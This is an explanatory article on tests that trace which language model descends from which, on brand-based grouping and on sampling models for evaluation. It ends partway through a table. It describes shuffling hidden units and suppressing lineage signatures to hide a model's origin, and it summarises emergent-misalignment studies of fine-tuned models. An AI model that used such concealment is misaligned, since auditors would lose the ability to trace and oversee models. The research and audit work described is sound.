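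The tester samples the suspected parent's training examples, notes when each appeared in training, and obtains the log-likelihood that the suspected descendant assigns to each. The test statistic is the rank correlation between these log-likelihoods and the examples' training order. Because some texts are easier to predict than others, the tester can first subtract an unrelated reference model's log-likelihoods. If the suspected descendant doesn't come from the parent's training run, any correlation is due to chance, and the tester can calculate an exact p-value regardless of the suspected descendant's training data.

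Pythia 6.9B, a research model, has two versions, one trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues checked both against the training order of the second version. The second version showed a clear correlation, while the first showed almost none. Across more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases.

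A variant of the test works from text alone, such as the posts of a suspected bot. It needs a few hundred tokens if the tester can repeat the last part of the parent model's training on reshuffled data, and several hundred thousand otherwise.

The test requires the parent model's training data in its original order. Outsiders have this data for Pythia and OLMo, so they can test whether an undocumented model descends from either. Alibaba hasn't released Qwen's training data, so only Alibaba could test for descent from Qwen.

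### Rebuilding a family tree

Measures of similarity come out the same whichever way round the tester compares two models, so they can't separate parent from child. Direction matters if, for example, someone finds a flaw in one model and wants to know which others inherited it. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, work out direction from the way fine-tuning accumulates. Fine-tuning on a task raises the log-likelihood of that task's examples, and later descendants inherit the rise. For any two models f and m, and each task τ, Ogawa and colleagues calculate

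δ_τ(f → m) = average over the examples of [S_m(x, y) − S_f(x, y)]

where S is a model's log-likelihood per token for the answer y to the prompt x. If f is the parent of m, δ should be large for the one task that separates them and close to zero for all others. If f is a grandparent, it should be large for two tasks. If f is a descendant of m, it should be negative. The method gives every ordered pair a score on this basis and selects the tree with the highest total.

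On 25 trees built from three base models and seven tasks, the method picked the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing in a tree of seven models. But the 74% comes from tests that used the actual fine-tuning examples. The method also assumes that the tester knows the full list of possible tasks, and the tester usually doesn't know which tasks an undocumented model was fine-tuned on. It further assumes that no model is missing from the collection and that nobody has merged two models into one.

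Ogawa and colleagues also describe an earlier method, MoTHer, that builds trees from weights instead. It links models whose weights are close together and infers which is the parent from how many extreme values each model's weights contain.

### Exact p-values from the weights

A tester with both models' weights can look for inheritance directly. Zhu and colleagues use the fact that the numbering of a model's hidden units (the intermediate values that each layer computes) is arbitrary. Reordering the units in a layer, along with the weights leading into and out of them, doesn't change the model's output. Fine-tuning keeps the numbering, but when developers train two models from separate random starts, unit 17 in one is no more likely to resemble unit 17 in the other than any other unit.

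For each layer, the test finds the best overall matching between the two models' units, based on how similar their weights are, and measures how closely that matching follows the original numbering. It then combines the results into one p-value. The test uses random reorderings of one model's units as equally plausible versions of that model, which makes the p-value exact.

The argument assumes that the distribution of random starting values does not depend on the order of the units, that the training method treats all units alike, and that the two models have the same architecture. Common optimisers treat all units alike, but a method that set each unit's learning rate by its index would not. Only one of the two models has to meet the first two conditions, so a developer can test a rival's model without trusting the rival's account of it. The argument holds whatever data either model was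 trained on.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. In their listed comparisons with Llama 2 7B, the p-values for its descendants were too small for the software to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁷), while those for unrelated models ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. One of the descendants, Llemma, had undergone further training equal to more than a third of Llama 2's own. The gap is wide enough that a tester can use a very strict threshold, and should, because at the usual 0.05 chance alone would flag about seven of the 141 unrelated pairs.

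The test also works where documentation is missing. Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, gave the same extremely small p-value when tested against Llama 2 70B, so the two share ancestry. Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same architecture as Llama 2 70B but not its weights, gave a p-value of 0.57.

### Models in disguise and borrowed parts

Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle its hidden units after fine-tuning, which would defeat the exact test without changing the model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust test. It matches the two models' hidden units twice, using two sets of internal values that any such shuffle must rearrange in the same way, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Its result is not a provably exact p-value, but it behaved like one across the 141 unrelated pairs.

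This version can compare models of different sizes, as well as individual layers. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhu and colleagues used the test to identify which ones. They also trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four points in training. The p-values were 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03, so a tester using a threshold of 0.05 would have wrongly called the last pair related.

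Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, deal with shuffling by using a quantity that it can't change. Each block of a transformer calculates a correction and adds it to the block's input. Multiplying the matrix that leads out of the hidden units by the one that leads into them gives a square matrix, M, in which the order of the units cancels out. Training tends to give M a component along the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). Unrelated models develop this component too, so Thakur and Khoury remove it:

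R = M − (tr(M)/d) · I

Here I is the identity matrix, d is its width and tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries. The remainder, R, is specific to one line of descent. The lineage score is the cosine similarity between the two models' R matrices, averaged over the layers. It is close to 1 for closely related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

The subtraction is essential. A test that used only the shared component had an AUROC of 0.417, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. AUROC is the probability that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one. The corrected score had an AUROC of 1.0 on two benchmarks, of 52 and 45 pairs, but these used small networks, the largest with about 30 million parameters.

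A comparison with Llama 2 7B is closer to real use. Llama 2 Chat scored 0.995, Vicuna 0.996 and CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, 0.336. None of seven unrelated models with a compatible architecture scored above 0.0004. Thakur and Khoury count a pair as related if it scores higher than every unrelated model, but with only seven unrelated models, this formally guarantees only a p-value of at most 1/8. The main evidence is the size of the gap, since even CodeLlama scored more than 800 times as high as any unrelated model.

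The score requires two models with the same number of layers and the same width. A low score doesn't rule out deliberate concealment. In an experiment on small networks, suppressing the signature to the level of unrelated models reduced performance by only 1.5%.

### Same base, same series or no relation

A yes-or-no test puts Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B in the same category as two models from rival companies, because neither pair shares weights. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use three categories instead: independent origin, same series (models of one generation that differ mainly in size) and shared base. They reduce every weight matrix W to a single number for its overall magnitude,

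t(W) = √(Σ σᵢ²)

where the σᵢ are its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. The sequence of these numbers from the first layer to the last forms a profile of the model. To compare models of different depths, Chen and colleagues stretch the shorter profile to the length of the longer one. They then calculate the correlation, averaged over seven types of matrix.

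The method separated same-series pairs from shared-base pairs perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. It separated independent pairs from same-series pairs with an AUROC of 0.850. An older method based on the spread of the weights in each layer scored 0.655.

Distinguishing two sizes in a series from two unrelated models is harder because neither pair started from the same weights. Developers usually train each size from its own random initialization. The sizes share a design and a training procedure, so their profiles are loosely similar, but unrelated developers often make similar choices. Llama 2 7B and 13B scored 0.45, for instance, while Llama 3.1 8B and the unrelated Mistral 7B scored 0.62. A fine-tune, by contrast, starts from its base model's weights, so the two profiles are nearly identical. The lowest score for two models with a shared base was 0.997, and the highest for two sizes in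 a series was 0.930.

Series scores are also fragile. When Chen and colleagues added a little random noise to the weights, the score for Gemma 2B and 7B fell from 0.62 to 0.03, while every shared-base pair stayed at 0.998 or above. The 0.850 also depends on just ten same-series pairs, and one of them, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, may not belong in that group because Mistral may have reused some weights. A method that compares attention weights directly gave that pair a score of 0.67 and each of the other nine less than 0.09. The profile is good evidence for a shared base, but a middling score is weak evidence of who made a model.

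### The dispute over Solar and GLM

In January 2026, a public accusation of copying in South Korea depended on the choice of statistic. Five teams were competing in a government project to build a national AI model, and the rules required them to develop it from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko Seok-hyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, claimed on 1 January that Upstage had derived its entry, Solar Open 100B, from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters.

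LayerNorm parameters are multipliers that keep a model's internal values in a workable range. They typically start at 1, and after training they remain largely positive and cluster around a common level. Ko measured their similarity by cosine, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers. Two lists of positive numbers point in much the same direction as long as each stays fairly close to its own average, even if their ups and downs have nothing in common. In that case the cosine is roughly

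cos ≈ 1 / √((1 + c₁²)(1 + c₂²))

where c₁ and c₂ are each list's standard deviation divided by its mean. If both are 0.18, the formula gives 0.97. Unrelated models can therefore easily reach 96.8%.

Ko's company, Sionic AI, later revised the analysis. *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* subtracts each list's mean before comparing, which turns the cosine into a Pearson correlation, and adds the controls that the original claim lacked. Solar and GLM had a cosine of 0.99 at their best-matching layer, but so did Microsoft's unrelated Phi-3.5-MoE when compared with either of them. After the subtraction, all three pairs had correlations of about 0.02 or lower, while INTELLECT-3, a fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, kept a correlation of about 1.00 with it.

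Another check needs no outside model. If Upstage had copied GLM, Solar's layer 10 should resemble GLM's layer 10 more than it resembles GLM's layer 30. But the average cosine similarity was 0.95 for layers with the same number and 0.94 for pairs with different numbers.

Sionic AI concluded that comparing LayerNorm parameters alone can't establish whether one model derives from another. By Upstage's count, these parameters make up only about 0.0004% of Solar, so comparing them leaves nearly all of the model unexamined. Upstage settled the matter with its training records. According to Digital Today, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs and checkpoints on 2 January to about 70 people from industry and government and some 2,000 online viewers. Kim also said that about 41% of Solar's vocabulary appeared in the other model's, whereas tokenizers from the same family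 generally share more than 70%. Ko apologised the next day.

### Naver's borrowed vision encoder

A few days later, people in developer communities made a similar claim about the vision encoder in HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, a model from another contestant, Naver Cloud, and this one held up. The encoder turns images and video into data the language model can use. According to Korea Times' *National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* (2026), its weights matched those of Alibaba's Qwen encoder with a cosine similarity above 99.5% and a Pearson correlation above 98.9%. A shared average can't explain the Pearson correlation, because the calculation subtracts each encoder's average. Naver acknowledged using outside technology.

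The correlation is strong evidence that Naver started from the weights of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder and that further training changed them little. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), Naver's technical report, says that the encoder adopts Qwen2.5-VL's architecture and that Naver continued to train it to recognise Korean text and landmarks. The report doesn't give the source of the starting weights, so a reader could reasonably have assumed that Naver borrowed only the design.

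The match covers the encoder but not the language model, which the report describes as pretrained separately, beginning with 6 trillion tokens. A lineage record should therefore have an entry for each major component. It should also be dated, because Naver has since built its own vision encoder, HyperCLOVA X CLIP (NAVER, *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves*, 2026).

### Shared weights and later training

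A lineage test can show that two models had a common starting point, but not what their developers trained them to do afterwards. Two models that score as closely related can still differ completely in what they refuse. Thakur and Khoury gave Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna almost identical scores against Llama 2, although different teams had post-trained them. When Chen and colleagues compared model profiles, all 20 pairs with a shared base scored between 0.997 and 1.000, whether the later training was supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning.

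Two models with unrelated weights may still not be independent in their behaviour. Thakur and Khoury trained small student models, starting from random weights, to imitate a teacher. Distillation made the students agree with the teacher more often, but their average lineage score was 0.002, no higher than the 0.003 for models with no connection. Zhu and colleagues define such pairs as independent. Olmo 3 learned some of its refusals from answers written by DeepSeek R1, but a test of weights would still correctly classify the two models as unrelated.

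## Grouping models: why brand names mislead

People who compare open-weight models often group them by brand, meaning a product name such as Qwen, Llama or DeepSeek. They might put four Qwen models in one block of a results table, or conclude that Llama models refuse too much. Grouping by brand makes sense only if models with the same name were trained in much the same way and models with different names weren't, and neither is reliably true.

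### One brand on several bases

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model built on its own V3 base model. It also released six smaller models under the name DeepSeek-R1-Distill. Four of these started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and two from those of Meta's Llama 3, so none of them is built on R1's weights. DeepSeek fine-tuned each one, without reinforcement learning, on about 800,000 examples it had put together using R1.

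They also started with different amounts of post-training. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version began as Llama 3.1 8B, a base model. The 70-billion version began as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an assistant that Meta had already trained to refuse some requests. If a tester finds that the larger one refuses more often, the reason could be its size or refusals that it learned from Meta and kept through DeepSeek's fine-tuning. Many people who run these models on their own computers call all of them "DeepSeek-R1", which hides which model each one started from.

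### Composer 2 and its unnamed base

Models from different brands can also share a base model. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own. Within hours, according to VentureBeat, a developer named Fynn routed the editor's traffic through a debugging proxy and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and a co-founder said the company should have mentioned this from the start. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said it was proud that its model provided the foundation, and that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI.

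Cursor doesn't release Composer's weights, so outsiders couldn't run the more reliable lineage tests. They learned about Composer 2's base model by intercepting a carelessly chosen file name. Cursor had blocked such interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model and describes the later training. Cursor compared candidates on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, knew programming and tracked a program's state. It chose Kimi K2.5 and continued pretraining it on mostly code, ending with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. It then used reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks, run in the same software its customers use.

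Cursor executive Lee Robinson said in eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into its Kimi base. Cursor's own training used the rest, about three times as much as Moonshot's. That is far above the EU's one-third threshold for taking on a provider's duties, and far more than the further training of Llemma, which could still be traced to Llama 2 through its weights.

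A developer's share of the compute doesn't measure its influence on the model's behaviour, though. Cursor aimed its training at programming. Besides correct code, it rewarded good coding style and clear communication, and it penalised wasted effort and poor use of tools, such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Its description of these rewards doesn't mention refusing harmful requests. The way Composer 2 responds to a request for help with fraud may therefore still come mostly from Moonshot's quarter of the training, unless the coding training weakened it. An evaluator would have to test Composer 2 alongside Kimi K2.5 to find out, but one who grouped models by brand would have no reason to compare the two.

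### Variants and generations under one name

A developer can also post-train one base in several ways. From its 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base, the Allen Institute made a Think model that reasons at length, an Instruct model that answers directly, and several "RL-Zero" models, including one for code, which were trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base. Alibaba's Qwen3 range also includes instruct, thinking and coder versions. These Olmo models share a base, but a refusal rate for "Olmo 3 7B" would mean little without the rest of the name. A suffix also doesn't always show at which stage the training of two models diverged. A "Coder" model may have had extra pretraining on code as well as different post-training.

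Cursor did something similar with Kimi K2.5. According to *Composer*, Cursor's product page for the series, Composer 2.5 starts from the same checkpoint as Composer 2, but Cursor's own training now makes up 85% of the compute. The score on the harder version of Cursor's internal coding benchmark rose from 52.2% to 63.2%. Because both models share a base, the gain must come from the later training, a conclusion that the same comparison wouldn't support for most pairs of models with consecutive version numbers.

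Successive generations often have less in common. Meta pretrained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and then used RLHF with separate reward models. It pretrained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens and relied on DPO instead. Llama 4 also switched to a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which only some of the parameters work on each token. As the weight tests showed, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B are unrelated. The shared name is the only basis for using Meta's detailed account of the Llama 2 preference data to explain a refusal by Llama 4.

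The next Composer model will also share neither weights nor pretraining with Composer 2.5, because Cursor is training it from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. The brand can also change while the model stays the same. The product page now opens with the notice "Cursor is now Grok Build".

### Distillation from other companies' models

Models can also be linked through a teacher model that neither the brand nor the weights reveal. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleges that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in violation of Anthropic's terms of service.

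| Company | Exchanges alleged | What the company was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading by rubric, "censorship-safe" rewording of political questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

Moonshot's alleged exchanges could have filled a fine-tuning set the size of Olmo 3 32B Think's, while DeepSeek's would have made up about 7% of one. Anthropic attributed the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. Even if this attribution is correct, it doesn't show which answers the companies kept or which models they trained on them. The case against MiniMax comes closest to showing this, because Anthropic matched the timing to the company's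 public product roadmap and detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. Their joint cybersecurity advisory calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies allege that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot published K3's weights in July, so any Fable 5 data would have had to enter K3's training late, during post-training.

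Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may mean later V3 models, since DeepSeek kept updating the series, but Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the stated period. The list therefore supports a suspicion about DeepSeek as a company, but readers can't use it to identify the teachers of a particular checkpoint.

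Anthropic's post includes no reply from the three companies. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation drawing on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic and the US agencies also accept that distillation is legitimate, but they object to these companies using it on other companies' models without permission and on a very large scale.

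Even if every allegation is true, Kimi and DeepSeek models may not have inherited Claude's alignment. A student learns refusals from a teacher mainly if its developer sends the teacher requests that call for refusal, as the Allen Institute did with DeepSeek R1 for Olmo. Most of the alleged requests to Claude concerned coding, reasoning and tools, where refusals are rare. Anthropic itself argues that models made this way are unlikely to keep its safeguards, but it reports no test of this in its post.

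Two of the alleged uses are closer to alignment. If DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, its model could have picked up some of Claude's judgement of what makes a good answer, even if it never imitated Claude's sentences. If DeepSeek had Claude reword political questions, Claude would have supplied the words but DeepSeek would have decided which subjects to avoid, so it would be wrong to attribute the resulting behaviour to Anthropic's policy.

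### How well brands predict behaviour

A brand could still help predict a model's behavior, even if it is a poor guide to how the model was trained. One way to check is to treat several models of each brand the same way and see whether they react alike. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) did this in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too.

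Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned each of 12 open-weight models on 5,400 examples of code, once with insecure examples and once with secure ones. Each version then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Any fine-tuning can weaken alignment a little, so the difference between the two versions' average scores measures the harm from insecure code in particular. They repeated the experiment with a second random seed. In this table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

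| Model | Parameters | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No effect | No effect |

Within both Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, some models showed the effect and others did not. Qwen3-235B showed it with both seeds, the 30B base model showed it with one, and the 30B instruct and 4B models showed it with neither. Llama 3.1 70B showed it with one seed, and the two 8B Llama models showed it with neither. Averaged over the two seeds, the gap for Llama 70B was 1.53, closer to Qwen3-235B's 1.12 than to the near-zero gap of the Llama 8B instruct model.

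Model size is an alternative explanation. Across 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o at an estimated 200 billion parameters, the correlation between size and the effect was 0.67, so size accounts for about 45% of the variation. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 showed the effect, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. But the only open-weight models above 200 billion parameters came from DeepSeek and Alibaba, so we can't tell from this study whether a Llama model of that size would have shown as strong an effect.

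Post-training probably matters too. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base model have the same brand and size, yet the average gap was 3.74 for the assistant and 1.82 for the base. The pattern reversed in Qwen3 at 30 billion parameters, where the base model showed some effect and the instruct version showed none. Each comparison uses only one pair of models, and the results varied a lot between seeds, but they are a good reason to record the exact checkpoint. Even the label "Qwen3-235B" is ambiguous, because Alibaba has released an original version with switchable reasoning and separate instruct and thinking versions.

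A second test is whether models from one brand are especially useful for predicting others from the same brand. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, looked for ways to weight benchmark questions so that the total score ranks models by how helpful or honest their answers are, as judged by a reward model. They learned the weights from 64 models of a single family (Qwen2, Llama, Mistral, Gemma or Phi), then applied them to larger Llama or Qwen models. Across 24 trials, covering two target families, three size ranges and four reward-model settings, the best training family matched the target family 11 times. They concluded that choosing the training family to match the target is not very different from choosing at random.

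With five equally likely families, chance would give 20%, or about five matches, and 11 or more would come up only about 0.4% of the time. By that standard the brand did help. But the families were not equally good. Qwen gave the best result in 10 trials, Mistral in 7, Llama in 6, Gemma in 1 and Phi in none. Half the targets were Llama models and half were Qwen models, so if the winner had nothing to do with the target, the expected share of matches would be

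½ × 6/24 + ½ × 10/24 = 1/3

That is 8 matches out of 24. If the same winners were assigned to the targets at random, 11 or more would match about one time in ten. The trials also overlap heavily, since every model above 70 billion parameters also counts as one above 30 billion and above 13 billion. This overlap weakens the evidence further. The result is consistent with a modest advantage for the matching family, or with none.

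In this experiment, Gutierrez and colleagues took each model's "family" from its Hugging Face metadata, which generally follows architecture, so family can differ from brand. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, for example, would count as Qwen. The experiment recorded only which family came first, not by how much.

There is better evidence that lineage predicts performance. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, used results from 2,934 models on about 21,000 benchmark questions to predict whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. Their method describes each model u by a list of numbers, m_u, and each question by another list, and fits both to the known results. It then adds a penalty that pulls relatives together:

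penalty = ½ Σ A_uv ‖m_u − m_v‖²

A_uv is 1 if one of the two models was made from the other by fine-tuning or merging, and 0 otherwise. The penalty grows as the descriptions of a parent and child differ more, so results from a well-tested parent can make up for a child having few of its own. Using lineage raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. The comparison method already used each model's size and its architecture, in 50 categories such as Qwen 2 and Gemma 2, so lineage added information that these brand-like labels had missed.

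All six benchmarks test skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. The gain may not carry over to refusals, because a short fine-tune can change those considerably while leaving skills intact. Lineage is also probably less informative about a model like Composer 2, whose later training used more compute than the training of its base model.

### The case for using brands

Brand names are still useful for grouping models because they are public, while developers may not disclose the base checkpoint and usually keep the training recipe secret. A developer also tends to reuse data, staff, graders and written policies across models, so its models can behave alike even when they share no weights. If an evaluator knows only that Alibaba made a new model, earlier Qwen models are a sensible starting point.

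Some research supports this. Zhang and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Tamura and colleagues, found that model family was among the most important factors for predicting benchmark scores, along with the amount of pretraining data and the batch size. But their families were groups like Llama 2 and Pythia, so each covered one generation rather than a whole brand. Gutierrez and colleagues used question weights learned from older Qwen models to rank newer ones, and got correlations of 0.55 to 0.90, compared with 0.32 to 0.72 for unweighted scores. The improvement for Llama was similar. Something carries over between generations, but it may have little to do with the brand, because the method also worked across mixed collections of models.

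The assumption that models from one brand share a policy is harder to check. DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash differed by more than 26 points on Reflection's fraud test, so at least some of their behavior changed between two closely numbered releases. Evaluators do best to treat a brand as a first guess and drop it once they have better information.

### Grouping by four columns

A brand name conflates four things that are better recorded separately: who released the model, which weights it started from, how the developer trained it further, and which other models' outputs it may have been trained on. Here are the entries for six models.

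| Model | Developer | Base checkpoint | Recipe | Suspected teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | DeepSeek | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | SFT on about 800,000 examples, after Meta's post-training | DeepSeek-R1 (documented) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5 32B | SFT on about 800,000 examples | DeepSeek-R1 (documented) |
| Composer 2 | Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | More pretraining on code, short SFT, reinforcement learning on coding | Unknown |
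| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Moonshot's own | SFT, reinforcement learning, distillation; alignment training unknown | Nine in-house specialists (documented); Claude Fable 5 (alleged by US agencies) |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Allen Institute | Olmo 3 32B | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning; published in full | DeepSeek R1, for safety answers (documented) |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | Alibaba's own, unreleased | Outline published; alignment data unknown | Unknown |

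The last column needs dates and a label for the strength of the evidence, such as "documented" or "alleged". The advisory accuses Alibaba of distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, but Qwen3 32B came out in April 2025, so the accusation doesn't belong in its row. For Kimi K3, an evaluator can run the analysis with and without the alleged link to Claude and report whether the conclusion changes.

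Which column to group by depends on the question. In a study of models' knowledge, the base model matters most, so DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model belongs with Meta's Llama 3.3. In a study of how models phrase refusals, the same model may have more in common with Olmo 3 32B Think, since both were trained on R1's outputs. Neither a brand name nor a weight test would group these two models, because they have different developers and unrelated weights.

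Models with "unknown" in the same column don't form a group. Composer 2 and Qwen3 32B are both marked "unknown" for teacher, but they could have had the same teacher, different ones or none. Models that share a known entry provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models. DeepSeek's six distilled models, for example, share one teacher and one set of training examples, so they shouldn't count as six separate tests of whether distillation weakens refusals.

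## Choosing the sample and counting related models

The choice of which models to test can determine the result of a comparison between groups of models. Someone who expects Qwen models to be fragile can usually find a fragile one. The best protection is to write down a selection rule before testing starts.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used such a rule in a benchmark of emergent misalignment. They started from Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, four brands in which earlier studies had produced the effect. They took each brand's most recent instruction-tuned model with 4 to 70 billion parameters as of September 2026, excluding mixture-of-experts models, and added four older Qwen and Gemma models to cover a range of sizes. They then fine-tuned every model on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and measured the rise in eight kinds of bad behaviour,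 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result.

| Model | Released | Why it is in the sample | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | December 2025 | Rule | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | Rule | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | Added for size | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 12B | March 2025 | Added for size | 0.220 |
| Gemma 3 4B | March 2025 | Added for size | 0.217 |
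| Qwen3 32B | April 2025 | Added for size | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | Rule | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | Rule | 0.001 |

The rule made a large difference for Qwen. It selected Qwen3.8 27B, which barely changed, but a researcher free to choose could have taken Qwen3 8B and reported 0.236 for the brand. The published confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test questions, not differences between models of the same brand. For instance, Gemma 3 12B's interval runs from 0.213 to 0.225, while Gemma 4 31B scored 0.079.

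Domingues and colleagues excluded mixture-of-experts models because they fine-tuned with LoRA and considered its effect on separate experts too different from its effect on an ordinary dense model. LoRA trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The sample therefore represents Meta and Mistral with less capable models than their flagships. Llama 3.3 is also 20 months older than Qwen3.8, so a difference between them could come from age as easily as from brand. The largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are also mixtures of experts, but the size limit would have ruled them out anyway.

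Even with this exclusion, the models weren't fully comparable. Qwen3.8 27B has a hybrid architecture, and LoRA reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues suggest this may explain its near-zero score. When a selection rule admits a model like this, the evaluator should keep it and report the average with and without it (here 0.23 and 0.26). Starting from brands already known to show the effect is reasonable for studying its form, but could exaggerate how common it is among open-weight models in general.

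Another kind of rule selects models by popularity. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025) used one to build the map of 1,018 models in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*. They ranked models with 1 to 13 billion parameters by downloads over 30 days, tried the top 1,100, and got usable results from 1,011. They kept the 1,000 most downloaded of those and added 18 DeepSeek models. Anyone can check such a rule, but it includes many related models. The nearest neighbour of Llama 3 8B on the map was a second upload with practically identical predictions, and most of the next nearest also had "Llama 3" in their names.

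### Why twenty models are rarely twenty observations

Suppose an evaluator wants the average refusal rate of open-weight models and tests n of them. If the models are independent and their rates have variance σ², the variance of the average is σ²/n. If they come in equal groups of relatives, it is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would give an equally precise average:

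n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models tested, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two models from the same group. If ρ is 0, relatives are no more alike than strangers. If it is 1, they are duplicates. For 20 models in four lineages of five, with ρ = 0.7,

n_eff = 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.7) = 20 / 3.8 ≈ 5.3

The margin of error is therefore almost twice what it would be for 20 independent models. Testing one model from each lineage would have given an effective sample size of 4, so the other 16 models add only about 1.3. Even an unlimited number of models from the same four lineages could not raise the effective sample size above 4/0.7, or about 5.7. Adding one model from an unrelated fifth lineage would raise it as far.

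This penalty applies to averages and to comparisons between lineages. Relatedness helps in comparisons within a lineage, because whatever the two models share cancels out. With ρ = 0.7, the variance of the difference is 0.6σ² for two related models and 2σ² for two unrelated ones.

ρ has to be estimated from data, and it may be higher for mathematics scores than for refusal rates. In the example, the effective sample would be 9.1 at ρ = 0.3 and 4.3 at ρ = 0.9. Four lineages are too few to estimate ρ well, so it is better to report a range than a single figure.

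### Grouping by brand or by base checkpoint

The calculation also depends on how the evaluator draws the groups. When they differ in size, the formula becomes

n_eff = n² / Σ mⱼ(1 + (mⱼ − 1)ρ)

where mⱼ is the number of models in group j. The same 20 models, with five under each of four brand names, could have any of these histories.

| What the models descend from | Effective sample at ρ = 0.7 |
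|---|---|
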